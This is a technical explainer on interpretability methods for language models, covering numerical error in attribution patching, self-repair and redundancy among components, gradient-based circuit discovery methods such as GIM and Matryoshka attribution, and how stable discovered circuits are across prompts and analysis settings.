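The rounding errors came from the forward pass, so repeating only the backward pass in float32 isn't enough to remove them. When Lee ran a float32 backward pass on activations from a bfloat16 forward pass, the result was almost identical to the bfloat16 gradient. On the image prompts, bfloat16 and float32 gradients had a median cosine similarity of about 0.02 in the lowest sixth of Gemma-4-12B's layers, but at least 0.98 in the upper half.

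The disagreement depended heavily on prompt length and on the model. For text-only prompts, the median similarity in the lowest layers was about 0.7 at 200 to 350 tokens, 0.48 at about 730 tokens and −0.13 at about 2,260. Qwen3.8-27B had much higher similarity on the image prompts, at 0.67 to 0.93. Most attribution studies use prompts of at most a few dozen tokens, where the problem may be mild, but researchers who attribute behaviour in long documents should test for it.

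Float32 takes twice as much memory as bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues reduce this extra memory use by storing the weights in 16 bits and doing the arithmetic in float32. The same arrangement brought Pythia-70M's loss back down to 4.56.

### Shrinking the patch

The second test applies only a fraction h of the patch and scales up the result:

D(h) = [M(a + hδ) − M(a)] / h

At h = 1 this is the measured effect. As h approaches zero, it approaches the gradient estimate. Suppose the metric is a single logit with the value 20, and moving a fraction h of the way raises it by 0.5h + 0.5h². The gradient estimate is 0.5 and the measured effect is 1. Rounding only the final logit gives:

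| h | Exact D(h) | bfloat16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0 | 0.550 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0 | 0.505 |
| 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.496 |
| 0.000001 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

Curvature causes the gradual fall from 1 to 0.5, and the sudden drop to 0 occurs when the change in the logit is so small that it rounds to zero. In bfloat16 this happens before D(h) gets close to the gradient, so the test needs float32.

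Even float32 has limited precision. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed the input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B in extremely small steps. Most steps had no effect on the final activation, so the median rate of change was zero. But a few steps made the activation jump, and dividing even a small jump by a tiny step gives a huge number, so the mean rate was between about 260,000 and 8.8 million. Islam and colleagues call this behaviour chaotic, but they note that it is a property of the program running with finite precision, not of the underlying mathematical function.

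We should therefore look for a range of step sizes over which D(h) stays nearly constant:

- If D(h) settles at the gradient estimate and moves away as h grows, the error comes from curvature.
- If it settles at a different value, the backward pass and the patch are probably not computing the effect of the same change. This test could help to explain the factual-recall errors in Pythia-410M that extra gradients failed to remove.
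- If it never settles, rounding takes over before the steps are small enough for the gradient to be accurate.

The last case occurs in practice. Lee ran a similar test in Gemma-4-12B by moving the trainable weights along the gradient and dividing the actual fall in the loss by the predicted fall. A ratio of 1 means that the gradient was right. The results in float32 for five image prompts were:

| Step length | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 |
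|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 0.00001 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 1.16 | 0.77 | −0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.06 |

At the shortest step, the changes in the loss were too small to measure reliably in float32. For prompts 2 and 3, the gradient was roughly right over a range of longer steps. For prompts 1 and 4, no step length gave a stable ratio near 1. Higher precision would make the gradient more exact on those two prompts, but the gradient still wouldn't be a good predictor of the effect of a change as large as a typical patch.

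## What do single-component estimates miss when components interact?

So far, error has meant the gap between the gradient estimate and the effect that patching would measure. But even an estimate with no error can mislead a researcher, because the effect of changing one component alone may be the wrong thing to measure.

Suppose three components each output 1 in the base run and 0 in the source run, and the metric is

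M = a + b − ab + 0.3c

The first three terms are an OR gate, since they equal 1 if either a or b is 1. M is 1.3 in the base run. Patching a or b alone leaves it at 1.3, but patching both lowers it by 1. The slope with respect to a is 1 − b = 0, so attribution patching correctly predicts that patching a alone has no effect. A more accurate estimator would not reveal that a and b matter either, because the exact effect of patching each one alone is zero.

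Components interact when the effect of changing them together differs from the sum of their separate effects. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so we can't measure every combination.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found this problem in the indirect-object circuit. When they removed the Name Mover Heads, backup heads that had contributed little before began to copy the name instead. Later work traced part of this effect to heads that lower a token's score when earlier components promote it, and stop doing so when the promotion stops. Researchers use the term self-repair for any response by later components that offsets a change to an earlier one.

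Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and computed

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect on that logit

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and its replacement adds nothing. If no later component changed its output in response, the logit would fall by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

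They found self-repair in the later layers of models from several families. It was usually incomplete, so removing a head still did some damage. On some tokens, later components barely compensated, while on others they overcompensated so much that the prediction improved without the head. For some heads in Pythia-410M with large direct effects, those effects showed no clear relationship with the change in the logit. We therefore can't recover a head's direct effect by multiplying its measured effect by a fixed factor.

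Normalisation causes some of the self-repair. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so replacing it with unrelated content makes the stream shorter. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything else. If the divisor goes from S to S′ and no other component responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

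With an original logit of 15, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a direct effect that falls by 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from MLP neurons that partly erase what a head has written to the residual stream. Removing the head's contribution also removes this erasure. Only a few neurons do most of the erasing on any one prompt, and they differ between prompts.

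Attribution patching estimates the total effect, so it includes these responses to the extent that a linear approximation can predict them. The component in the earlier cancellation example, with a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9.5, behaves like a self-repaired head. Its total effect of 0.5 measures how much the output would change if the component were removed, while its direct effect of 10 measures what it contributes when it is present.

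### Redundancy inside one attention head

Edin and colleagues identified another form of self-repair, which comes from the softmax in attention. Suppose a head gives three positions the weights [0.5, 0.5, 0], and their values are the single numbers [1, 1, 0]. Removing a position's score means that the softmax shares its weight among the others:

| Scores removed | Weights | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
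| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

The last row treats the third weight as extremely small rather than exactly zero, since a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.

The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Let s_j be the score at position j, w_j its weight and g_j the slope of the metric with respect to that weight. Raising s_j raises w_j at the rate w_j(1 − w_j) and lowers every other weight w_k at the rate w_j w_k. By the chain rule,

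∂M/∂s_j = g_j w_j(1 − w_j) − Σ_{k≠j} g_k w_j w_k

The weights sum to one, so 1 − w_j is the sum of the other weights. Substituting this gives

∂M/∂s_j = w_j Σ_k w_k (g_j − g_k)

Each term is small if w_k is small or if g_j and g_k are nearly equal, so every term is small when all the positions with substantial weight make the same contribution. The gain from attending more to one position then cancels the loss from attending less to the others.

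With the slightly more realistic weights [0.49, 0.49, 0.02], the output is 0.98 and the gradient for the first score is 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0098. Removing that score lowers the output by about 0.02, while removing the first two scores together lowers it by 0.98.

Unlike the tiny gradient of a saturated attention weight, this small gradient is accurate, because changing one key's attention score has little effect. Kramár and colleagues' exact softmax calculation would therefore also attribute almost no effect to a single key.

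Queries are different, because patching one query can change all the scores at once. In the example, patching in a query that lowers the first two scores by 8 each reduces the output by 0.96, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.16. Attention self-repair therefore does make the estimate wrong for queries, and recomputing the softmax corrects the error.

Edin and colleagues searched for such cases among the most important 1% of attention weights. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal slopes g. Every input had some, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together did more damage than the total from removing each one separately. The exact counts depend on the thresholds, which they chose only to get examples to plot.

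### A backward pass for joint effects

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), changes the backward pass to approximate the effect of changing several interacting parts together. It takes about as much compute as attribution patching. GIM freezes the normalisation divisor and halves gradients at products, as described earlier. In the backward pass, it also divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 before recomputing the softmax, which makes the attention weights more even. Freezing the divisor also removes the compensation through normalisation that Rushing and Nanda measured.

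In the example, the higher temperature turns the weights [0.49, 0.49, 0.02] into about [0.45, 0.45, 0.09]. Putting these into the gradient formula gives 0.042 instead of 0.0098. The third position, whose value is different, now has enough weight to stop the gradient from cancelling.

Edin and colleagues developed the temperature rule by experiment and call it a naive solution. The rule assumes that a change always affects all the interacting scores. They chose a temperature of 2 using one model and two datasets, and much higher temperatures made the results worse.

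The temperature rule also seems to matter less than the other changes. When they blanked out the highest-scoring input words, removing the halving rule made the result worse in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 0.30. Removing the temperature rule made it worse in 17 and better in 9, and on average only about 0.01 worse. The temperature rule helped more consistently, in 20 of the 30, when they blanked out the lowest-scoring words instead. They didn't repeat this test on circuits.

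### Testing whole circuits

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to test how well a method finds circuits. Its tasks are indirect-object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

A method first scores every edge in the network. The benchmark then builds circuits of ten sizes, from the top 0.1% of edges to all of them, and sets the remaining edges to their values on the other prompt. If m is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, the faithfulness of a circuit is

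f = (m of the circuit − m with no edges kept) / (m of the full model − m with no edges kept)

MIB summarises the curve of f against circuit size in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. CPR can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out edges favouring the wrong answer can have a larger logit difference than the full model.

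Edin and colleagues report these averages:

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM had a higher CPR than the other gradient methods on every combination of model and task, but it only equalled EAP-IG on CMD. This may be because the CPR test ranks edges by signed scores, while the CMD test uses absolute values. A method that correctly finds a strongly harmful edge will exclude it from the CPR circuit but include it in the CMD circuit. Edin and colleagues regard this as a flaw in CMD. Even so, the results show that GIM is better at choosing edges that raise the logit difference, but not that its circuits match the full model more closely than EAP-IG's.

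### Worse estimates of single effects

*When Attribution Patching Lies* tested GIM on a different quantity, the measured effect of each attention head alone. GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, GIM raised the average error on the five largest effects from 18% to 55% of the full range. The exception was the task of completing a range of years in GPT-2 small, where GIM lowered the error from 44% to 41%.

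GIM also ranked heads less accurately in 17 of 18 comparisons, finding fewer of those with the largest measured effects. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, it found 24% of the top five heads, compared with 46% for plain attribution patching.

The two tests reward different answers, as we can see from the metric M = a + b − ab + 0.3c. The measured effects of patching a, b and c alone are 0, 0 and −0.3. A method that gives a and b large scores does badly on a test of single effects. A circuit test instead keeps the top components at their base values and sets the others to 0:

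| Order in which we keep components | M with one kept | M with two kept | M with all kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, b (by single effects) | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| a, b, c (by joint importance) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| a, c, b (best possible) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Ranking components by their exact single effects puts the least useful one first. Giving a and b equal credit for their joint effect produces a better one-component circuit, but the second component selected only duplicates the first.

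Edin and colleagues accept that whether to estimate the joint or the single effect depends on the causal question. The joint effect is appropriate if the change under study would alter several interacting scores, and otherwise the single effect is. It is hard to know which case applies to a component in an early layer, because the number of routes to later scores grows exponentially with depth.

Different targets may not explain all of GIM's error, because halving is wrong for a component that affects only one factor of a product. For example, an effect that passes only through the values of two later attention layers shrinks to a quarter of its proper size. However, GIM did better in a separate comparison on attention heads in Pythia-410M, where Zhang and Wang report that it reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. That comparison covered heads in general rather than the five with the largest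 effects, so GIM may improve typical estimates while distorting the most important ones.

If circuits depend on joint effects, exact patching of single edges should produce worse circuits than GIM. The evidence for this is mixed:

| Model and task | CPR, exact single-edge patching | CPR, five-step correction | CPR, GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 2.30 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 1.21 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
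| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 1.33 | 2.47 |

The middle column comes from Zhang and Wang, who applied their Hessian correction to individual edges. Its scores should be close to those of exact patching, because both methods are meant to measure the same single-edge effects. The large gap between them on Qwen suggests that differences in how the teams ran their methods also affect the scores. GIM still has the highest CPR on both Qwen tasks, as we would expect if joint effects matter there.

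### Redundant heads in small transformers

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, looked for redundancy in transformers small enough to test every component. Each had four layers and 20 components (16 attention heads and four MLP blocks). Ye trained them from scratch to reverse or sort lists of up to seven numbers, using up to ten random starting points per task, and tested them on lists of 8 to 11.

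For each component, Ye compared the size of a gradient with the fall in accuracy after replacing the component's output with its average. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting. In one sorting model it was −0.18.

In the sorting models, most of the components that the gradient ranked much higher than ablation did were heads in the second layer. Removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

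This ratio exaggerates the interaction, because it compares the joint loss with the average single loss instead of the sum of the single losses. Ye's counts average about 3.5 overrated heads per sorting model. If the joint test removed all of them, their separate losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that. The interaction also varied widely between models. In one model, removing the heads together caused a 14-point loss, compared with an average of 9 points for removing a single head. In another, joint removal caused a 73-point loss, although single removals caused no loss on average.

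Ye concludes that gradients overvalue redundant components, but the sorting results also support an almost opposite reading, that ablating one component at a time undervalues them. On sorting, removing two components that the gradient had overrated lowered performance by 25.4 points, while removing two that it had underrated lowered performance by 13.9. The gradient ranking therefore predicted the damage from joint removal better than single-component ablation did on this task. On reversal it predicted the damage less well, with losses of 10.1 points for the overrated pair and 36.4 for the underrated pair.

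These results provide little direct evidence about attribution patching, because Ye measured the size of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights, which involves no source prompt or patch difference. The metric may have created some of the interaction, because it counted an answer as correct only if every number was right. Small amounts of damage can each leave such a score unchanged but cause a mistake when combined. Ye didn't test any pretrained language models.

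### Learning an order

Mask learning trains for good circuits directly. It gives each component a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent so that the network keeps its performance while using few components. Older methods usually add a penalty for each component kept and need a separate training run for each circuit size.

Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced in September 2026, learns a single order for all sizes. Every component has a rating r_i, which starts at 0. Each training step works as follows:

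1. Choose a random budget k between 1 and N − 1, where N is the number of components.
2. Turn the ratings into mask weights α_i = σ(r_i + c), choosing c so that the weights add up to k.
3. Run the network, setting each component's output to α_i times the value it computes plus (1 − α_i) times its value from the source run.
4. Use backpropagation to adjust the ratings so that the model favours the base prompt's answer more strongly.

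For example, with ratings of 2, 0 and −2 and a budget of 1.5, the weights are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. A larger budget raises all three, so a component mostly kept in a small circuit is also kept in every larger one. The method takes its name from this nesting. Adding the same number to every rating doesn't change the weights, so the ratings define only an order, and we can't read them as effect sizes.

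This procedure can detect redundancy because it computes each gradient while the other components are partly replaced. In the OR gate, the slope with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 when b is fully present but 0.5 when b is half replaced.

The first training step is closely related to integrated gradients. All ratings start equal, so every mask weight is t = k/N. If F_i(t) is the slope of the metric with respect to α_i at that point, the slope with respect to the rating is

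t(1 − t) × (F_i(t) − average of F_j(t) over all components)

The factor t(1 − t) is the slope of the sigmoid, and the subtraction arises because the weights must still add up to k. Averaging over random budgets gives, for large N,

(1/6) × (G_i − average G), where G_i = ∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) F_i(t) dt

G_i is an integrated gradient with all components moving together, but it gives more weight to the middle of the path than to the ends. Subtracting the average doesn't change the order, so after one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected ranking is the same as that of integrated gradients with this weighting. Arora and colleagues also give a distribution of budgets that makes the weighting uniform.

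In the three-component example, G is ½ for a and b and 0.3 for c, so the first step ranks both redundant components above c. For a given sum of α_a and α_b, the product that M subtracts is smaller when α_a and α_b differ, so further training tends to widen any small difference between them. One of them can then fall below c, which improves the ranking to the best order in the table above.

On MIB's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, Matryoshka attribution averaged a CPR of 5.6 for edges, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It beat the runner-up by 46% to 343% on every combination of model and task. GIM's score of 2.13 came from the public test set, so it isn't directly comparable.

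The score is this high partly because the method directly maximises the logit difference, from which MIB computes CPR. A circuit with a faithfulness of 5.6 moves the logit difference 5.6 times as far as the full model does, so it isn't reproducing the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues point out that CPR can hide poor performance at some circuit sizes behind very high values at others, and that large circuits dominate the area under the faithfulness curve. Even a random ordering of edges gains about 0.25 from circuits that contain between half and all of the edges.

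They therefore added a measure called compactness, which is the share of examples on which the circuit still scores the right answer above the alternative, averaged with more weight on small circuits. On this measure, Matryoshka attribution either beat integrated gradients or came close, depending on the type of component. Choosing small budgets more often during training put it ahead but somewhat worsened its CPR.

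For whole heads and MLP blocks, the weaker gradient methods disagreed with Matryoshka attribution's learned rankings mainly about the MLP blocks. Exact patching of one component at a time gave rankings much closer to the learned ones, so at this coarse level, single-component effects can still be a reasonable guide to which components a circuit needs.

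## Why do attributions change with prompts and settings?

Each ranking and circuit described so far came from one set of prompts and one choice of settings. Repeating the analysis with different prompts or settings often gives a different circuit. Some of this change is real, because a component's effect can differ between prompts. Some comes from error in the gradient estimate, and this error also varies between prompts. The rest comes from the analyst's choices, such as the metric, the replacement activation and the number of edges to keep.

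### Variation between prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) compared how much edge effects vary across prompts with how much gradient estimates of those effects vary. They measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small by exact patching, one prompt at a time, and scored the same edges with edge attribution patching, using the indirect-object task and a task of completing a range of years. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's measured effect was often about half its mean, while the standard deviation of the gradient estimates often exceeded their mean.

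Méloux and colleagues conclude that the gradient method adds a lot of noise. But the estimates generally had a smaller standard deviation than the measured effects, as well as a smaller mean. The ratio rose because the mean shrank more. A method that misses the effect on some prompts, as attribution patching does when attention is saturated, could produce this pattern. Here is an invented example:

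| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Gradient estimate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.7 |

With more prompts of the same kind, the average estimate would settle at 0.25, not at the true average of 1.

### What averaging hides

An average attribution can be reliable even when attributions vary widely between prompts. If their standard deviation equals their mean, an average over 100 independent prompts is typically off by about 10%, and an average over 1,000 by about 3%.

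Averaging can also smooth out erratic gradients. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that help a model translate ambiguous words, such as pronouns, by attending to a clue in the context. For three heads, they set the attention on the clue to eleven values between 0.01 and 0.99 and computed the gradient at each. The gradient rose and fell and even changed sign on single examples, but its average over the dataset changed steadily in one direction. This helps explain why the averaged gradient was useful for finding heads that improved accuracy across the dataset, although it may reveal little about any one translation.

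The same averaging can cancel out an effect that changes sign between prompts, which is why Kramár and colleagues average absolute values instead. But absolute values create another problem:

| Component | Estimates on four prompts | Average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: small, steady effect | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B: large effect that changes sign | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
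| C: no effect, only estimation error | 0.5, −0.5, 0.4, −0.4 | 0 | 0.45 |

Averaging absolute values finds B, which the ordinary average misses, but it also ranks C above A. More prompts won't remove C's score, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from canceling. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, their average absolute value approaches about 0.8 times their standard deviation.

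EAP-IG usually averages the signed scores before taking absolute values to rank edges, so B would still score zero. Averaging the absolute scores instead would measure how much a component matters on a typical prompt, rather than its average effect.

### From scores to circuits

Building a circuit turns continuous scores into yes-or-no decisions about which edges to keep, so a small change in scores can change much of the circuit. Suppose three edges score 0.90, 0.51 and 0.50, and we keep the top two. If a new set of prompts lowers only the second score, from 0.51 to 0.49, the third edge replaces the second and half of the circuit changes.

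Researchers usually compare circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one. It ranges from 0 for circuits with no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits. Here the circuits share one edge out of three, so the index is 0.33.

Méloux and colleagues measured how stable EAP-IG circuits are in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Their tasks included subject–verb agreement. They made 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, and found a new circuit for each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

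| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. On the indirect-object task, bootstrap circuits were less stable in the Llama models (0.39 and 0.34) than in GPT-2 small (0.67). GPT-2 small scored 1.00 on subject–verb agreement, but its circuit for that task had only one edge.

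Oddly, reusing the original prompts changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than individual edges are to sampling. But the circuit error for Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects was 0.66 with bootstrap datasets and 0.15 with new ones. Resampling alone shouldn't cause such a large difference, so the underlying datasets probably differed in other ways too. I would not read much into the order of the three rows.

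The scoring method accounts for some of the instability. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces CEAP, which instead multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation over that step. In the earlier example with h = x² and M = h², CEAP gives the correct effect of 1, while EAP-IG gives 2/3. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts each, CEAP circuits overlapped with one another about as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and sometimes more.

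### Different wording, different circuit

CEAP didn't remove the differences between sentence templates. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups.

This seems to contradict the index of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The results are compatible if each paraphrased dataset contained a similar mix of templates, because the average scores would then change little. An average over templates may also describe a circuit that the model doesn't use for any single template. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can have any number of templates. But their evidence comes from gradient scores, so some of the difference between templates could be estimation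 error.

They are less worried about circuits whose faithfulness varies between prompts, because the score divides the change in the circuit's metric by the change in the full model's, which can be very small. If changing the prompt moves the full model's metric by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the circuit scores 21, where a perfect match would score 1, although the two changes differ by only 0.2.

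### The analyst's choices

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the settings. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, they compared each circuit with a reference circuit, the median of seven. On the year task, one setting had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the reference. It combined scores by their median instead of their sum, and took replacement activations from the paired prompt instead of an average. On the indirect-object task, averaging gradients at only the two original prompts gave an index of 0.071.

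These circuits were tiny. The 0.086 is 3 shared edges out of 35, and the 0.071 is 1 out of 14. On the year task, one circuit had 10 edges and the other 28, so the index couldn't have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller. On indirect objects, both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. Their low overlap is therefore weak evidence that the model has two different working mechanisms.

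Attributions also change with the strength of the intervention. When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the token vectors instead of using a source prompt, the circuits they found in GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise, and the overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested 15,840 combinations of settings on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The combinations varied the scoring objective, replacement activation, metric, threshold, prompt wording and sample of prompts, using only options from published code. Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits barely overlapped, with a Jaccard index of 0.04. Of the two most common conclusions, one placed the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers.

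Circuit size explains part of this disagreement. In about 23% of pairs, one circuit had 10 edges and the other at least 5,000, so their index couldn't exceed 0.002. The common "early" conclusion came from large circuits and the common "late" one from small circuits. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38% for random circuits.

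On this task, the analyst's choices affected the conclusions far more than the sample of prompts did, and the choice of metric affected them most. In the main analysis, these conclusions included the circuit's size class as well as its layers. Fixing the metric reduced the share of conflicting pairs from 73% to 59%, while fixing the sample of prompts reduced it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

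Maka and colleagues found that the choice of metric had an even larger effect. They scored how well gradients ranked useful heads above the rest, with 1 being perfect. In EuroLLM 1.7B, the score was 0.005 when the metric was the log-probability of the correct word and 0.536 when it was a loss that compared the correct word with the wrong alternatives.

### Is there a stable core?

Two circuits can have a low Jaccard index even when one contains the other, if they differ greatly in size. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that appear in the larger one. For indirect-object circuits found with different random seeds, the median Jaccard index was 0.53, but the median containment was 0.93.

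Different circuits may also do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rarer to common, and a mixed control. They used ACDC, which patches edges exactly, so gradient error can't explain the differences between circuits. Even within one band, circuits extracted with fresh prompts overlapped only partly, with an average Jaccard index between 0.39 in the largest model and 0.80 in the smallest.

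They then tested the edges that differed and found that those appearing in only one band achieved nothing alone. When added to the edges common to all five conditions, however, they helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own band. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The edges common to all five recovered only 14% to 71%, so requiring an edge to appear in every condition discards too many edges.

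Mahale found almost no agreement in behaviour between circuits, but many of those circuits came from very different settings and sizes. Bayat Makou and colleagues fixed the settings and checked that the circuits worked. Their result may not extend to gradient methods, because in the models above 160 million parameters, the gradient method EAP-IG recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC at the same circuit size.

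Gradient circuits also show signs of a stable core. When Méloux and colleagues varied everything at once on the year task, only 464 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits, and four edges appeared in more than 80% of them. They caution that instability doesn't prove that a model lacks a unique circuit, because some of it could come from limited data or approximation error. They also note that the Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so a stable core could exist even when the edges around it change.

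They suggest reporting the average index over at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if that average is at least 0.8. In their own bootstrap tests, only the one-edge circuit met this threshold.

### Consistent but not specific

A circuit can also be stable because it contains parts that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani tested this on the task circuits from their comparison of relevance patching and integrated gradients. They measured how much of the circuit for a single prompt belonged to the circuit for the whole task. The median was 88.6% for EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and 3.9% for circuits of neurons.

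They then removed the heads and MLP blocks in each task's EAP-IG circuit from the model. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. By contrast, removing a neuron circuit damaged its own task far more than other tasks.

The choice of unit affects how stable an attribution looks. A model has a few hundred to a thousand attention heads and MLP blocks, and many tasks use the same MLP blocks. It also has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the ones selected by attribution may differ from prompt to prompt even when they do similar work.

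### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee that small changes to the dataset won't alter a decision about a component. Their method can use any circuit-finding algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt independently with probability p, and repeat this to make 1,000 smaller datasets.
2. Find a circuit on each one.
3. Include a component if, after allowing for sampling error, more than a share τ of the circuits contain it. Exclude it if more than τ omit it. Otherwise abstain, which leaves it out of the final circuit.

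Adding, removing or replacing a prompt can change a vote only if that prompt survives deletion. The chance that r edited prompts all disappear is p^r, so r edits can change a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − p^r. A component with a share above τ therefore keeps its majority if

τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 0.5, or r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.9, the guarantee covers 9 edits.

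Anani and colleagues applied this to EAP-IG in GPT-2 small. On new prompts of the same kind, the certified circuits were as accurate as the ordinary ones, at 100%, but had 58% fewer edges on the indirect-object task and 75% fewer on the year task. On a harder indirect-object test with distracting clauses, certification raised accuracy from 85% to 91%.

The proof guarantees only that a component keeps its majority after the edits. Its share could still fall below τ, in which case the method would abstain and the final circuit would change. For the strongest language results, each of 100 prompts was deleted with probability p = 0.99, so the smaller datasets keep one prompt on average and about 37% of them should be empty. If the empty datasets counted against an edge, no edge could reach the required share of at least 85%, so the software must handle them in a way that the formula doesn't include.

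The guarantee also covers only changes to the dataset. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies circuits over continuous ranges of inputs and patched values, but Anani and colleagues note that its exact checks limit it to small models. Their method works with larger models, but it certifies the decisions of whichever algorithm it uses, including systematic mistakes. For example, if saturated attention makes EAP-IG miss the same edge on nearly every prompt, the vote will exclude that edge with high confidence.

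## How can estimates be checked and corrected without measuring everything?

Researchers usually check gradient estimates by patching the components with the largest estimates. Nanda proposed attribution patching as a way to narrow down hypotheses for further testing, rather than as a perfectly reliable measurement.

Patching the top-ranked components exposes overestimates, but it doesn't reveal large effects that the ranking placed too low, because each result describes only the component patched. Stopping once the measured effects become small assumes that there are no larger effects further down the list.

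To learn about missed components, we need some measurements from the rest of the list.

### Bounding the largest missed effect

Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the unverified components, so that each forward pass tests many of them at once:

1. Set aside the components with the largest estimates, which ordinary verification covers. In their tests there were 1,024 of these.
2. Pick a prompt pair at random, then include each remaining component in the subset with a small probability p, such as 0.01 or 0.03.
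3. Patch the whole subset together and record the change in the metric.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
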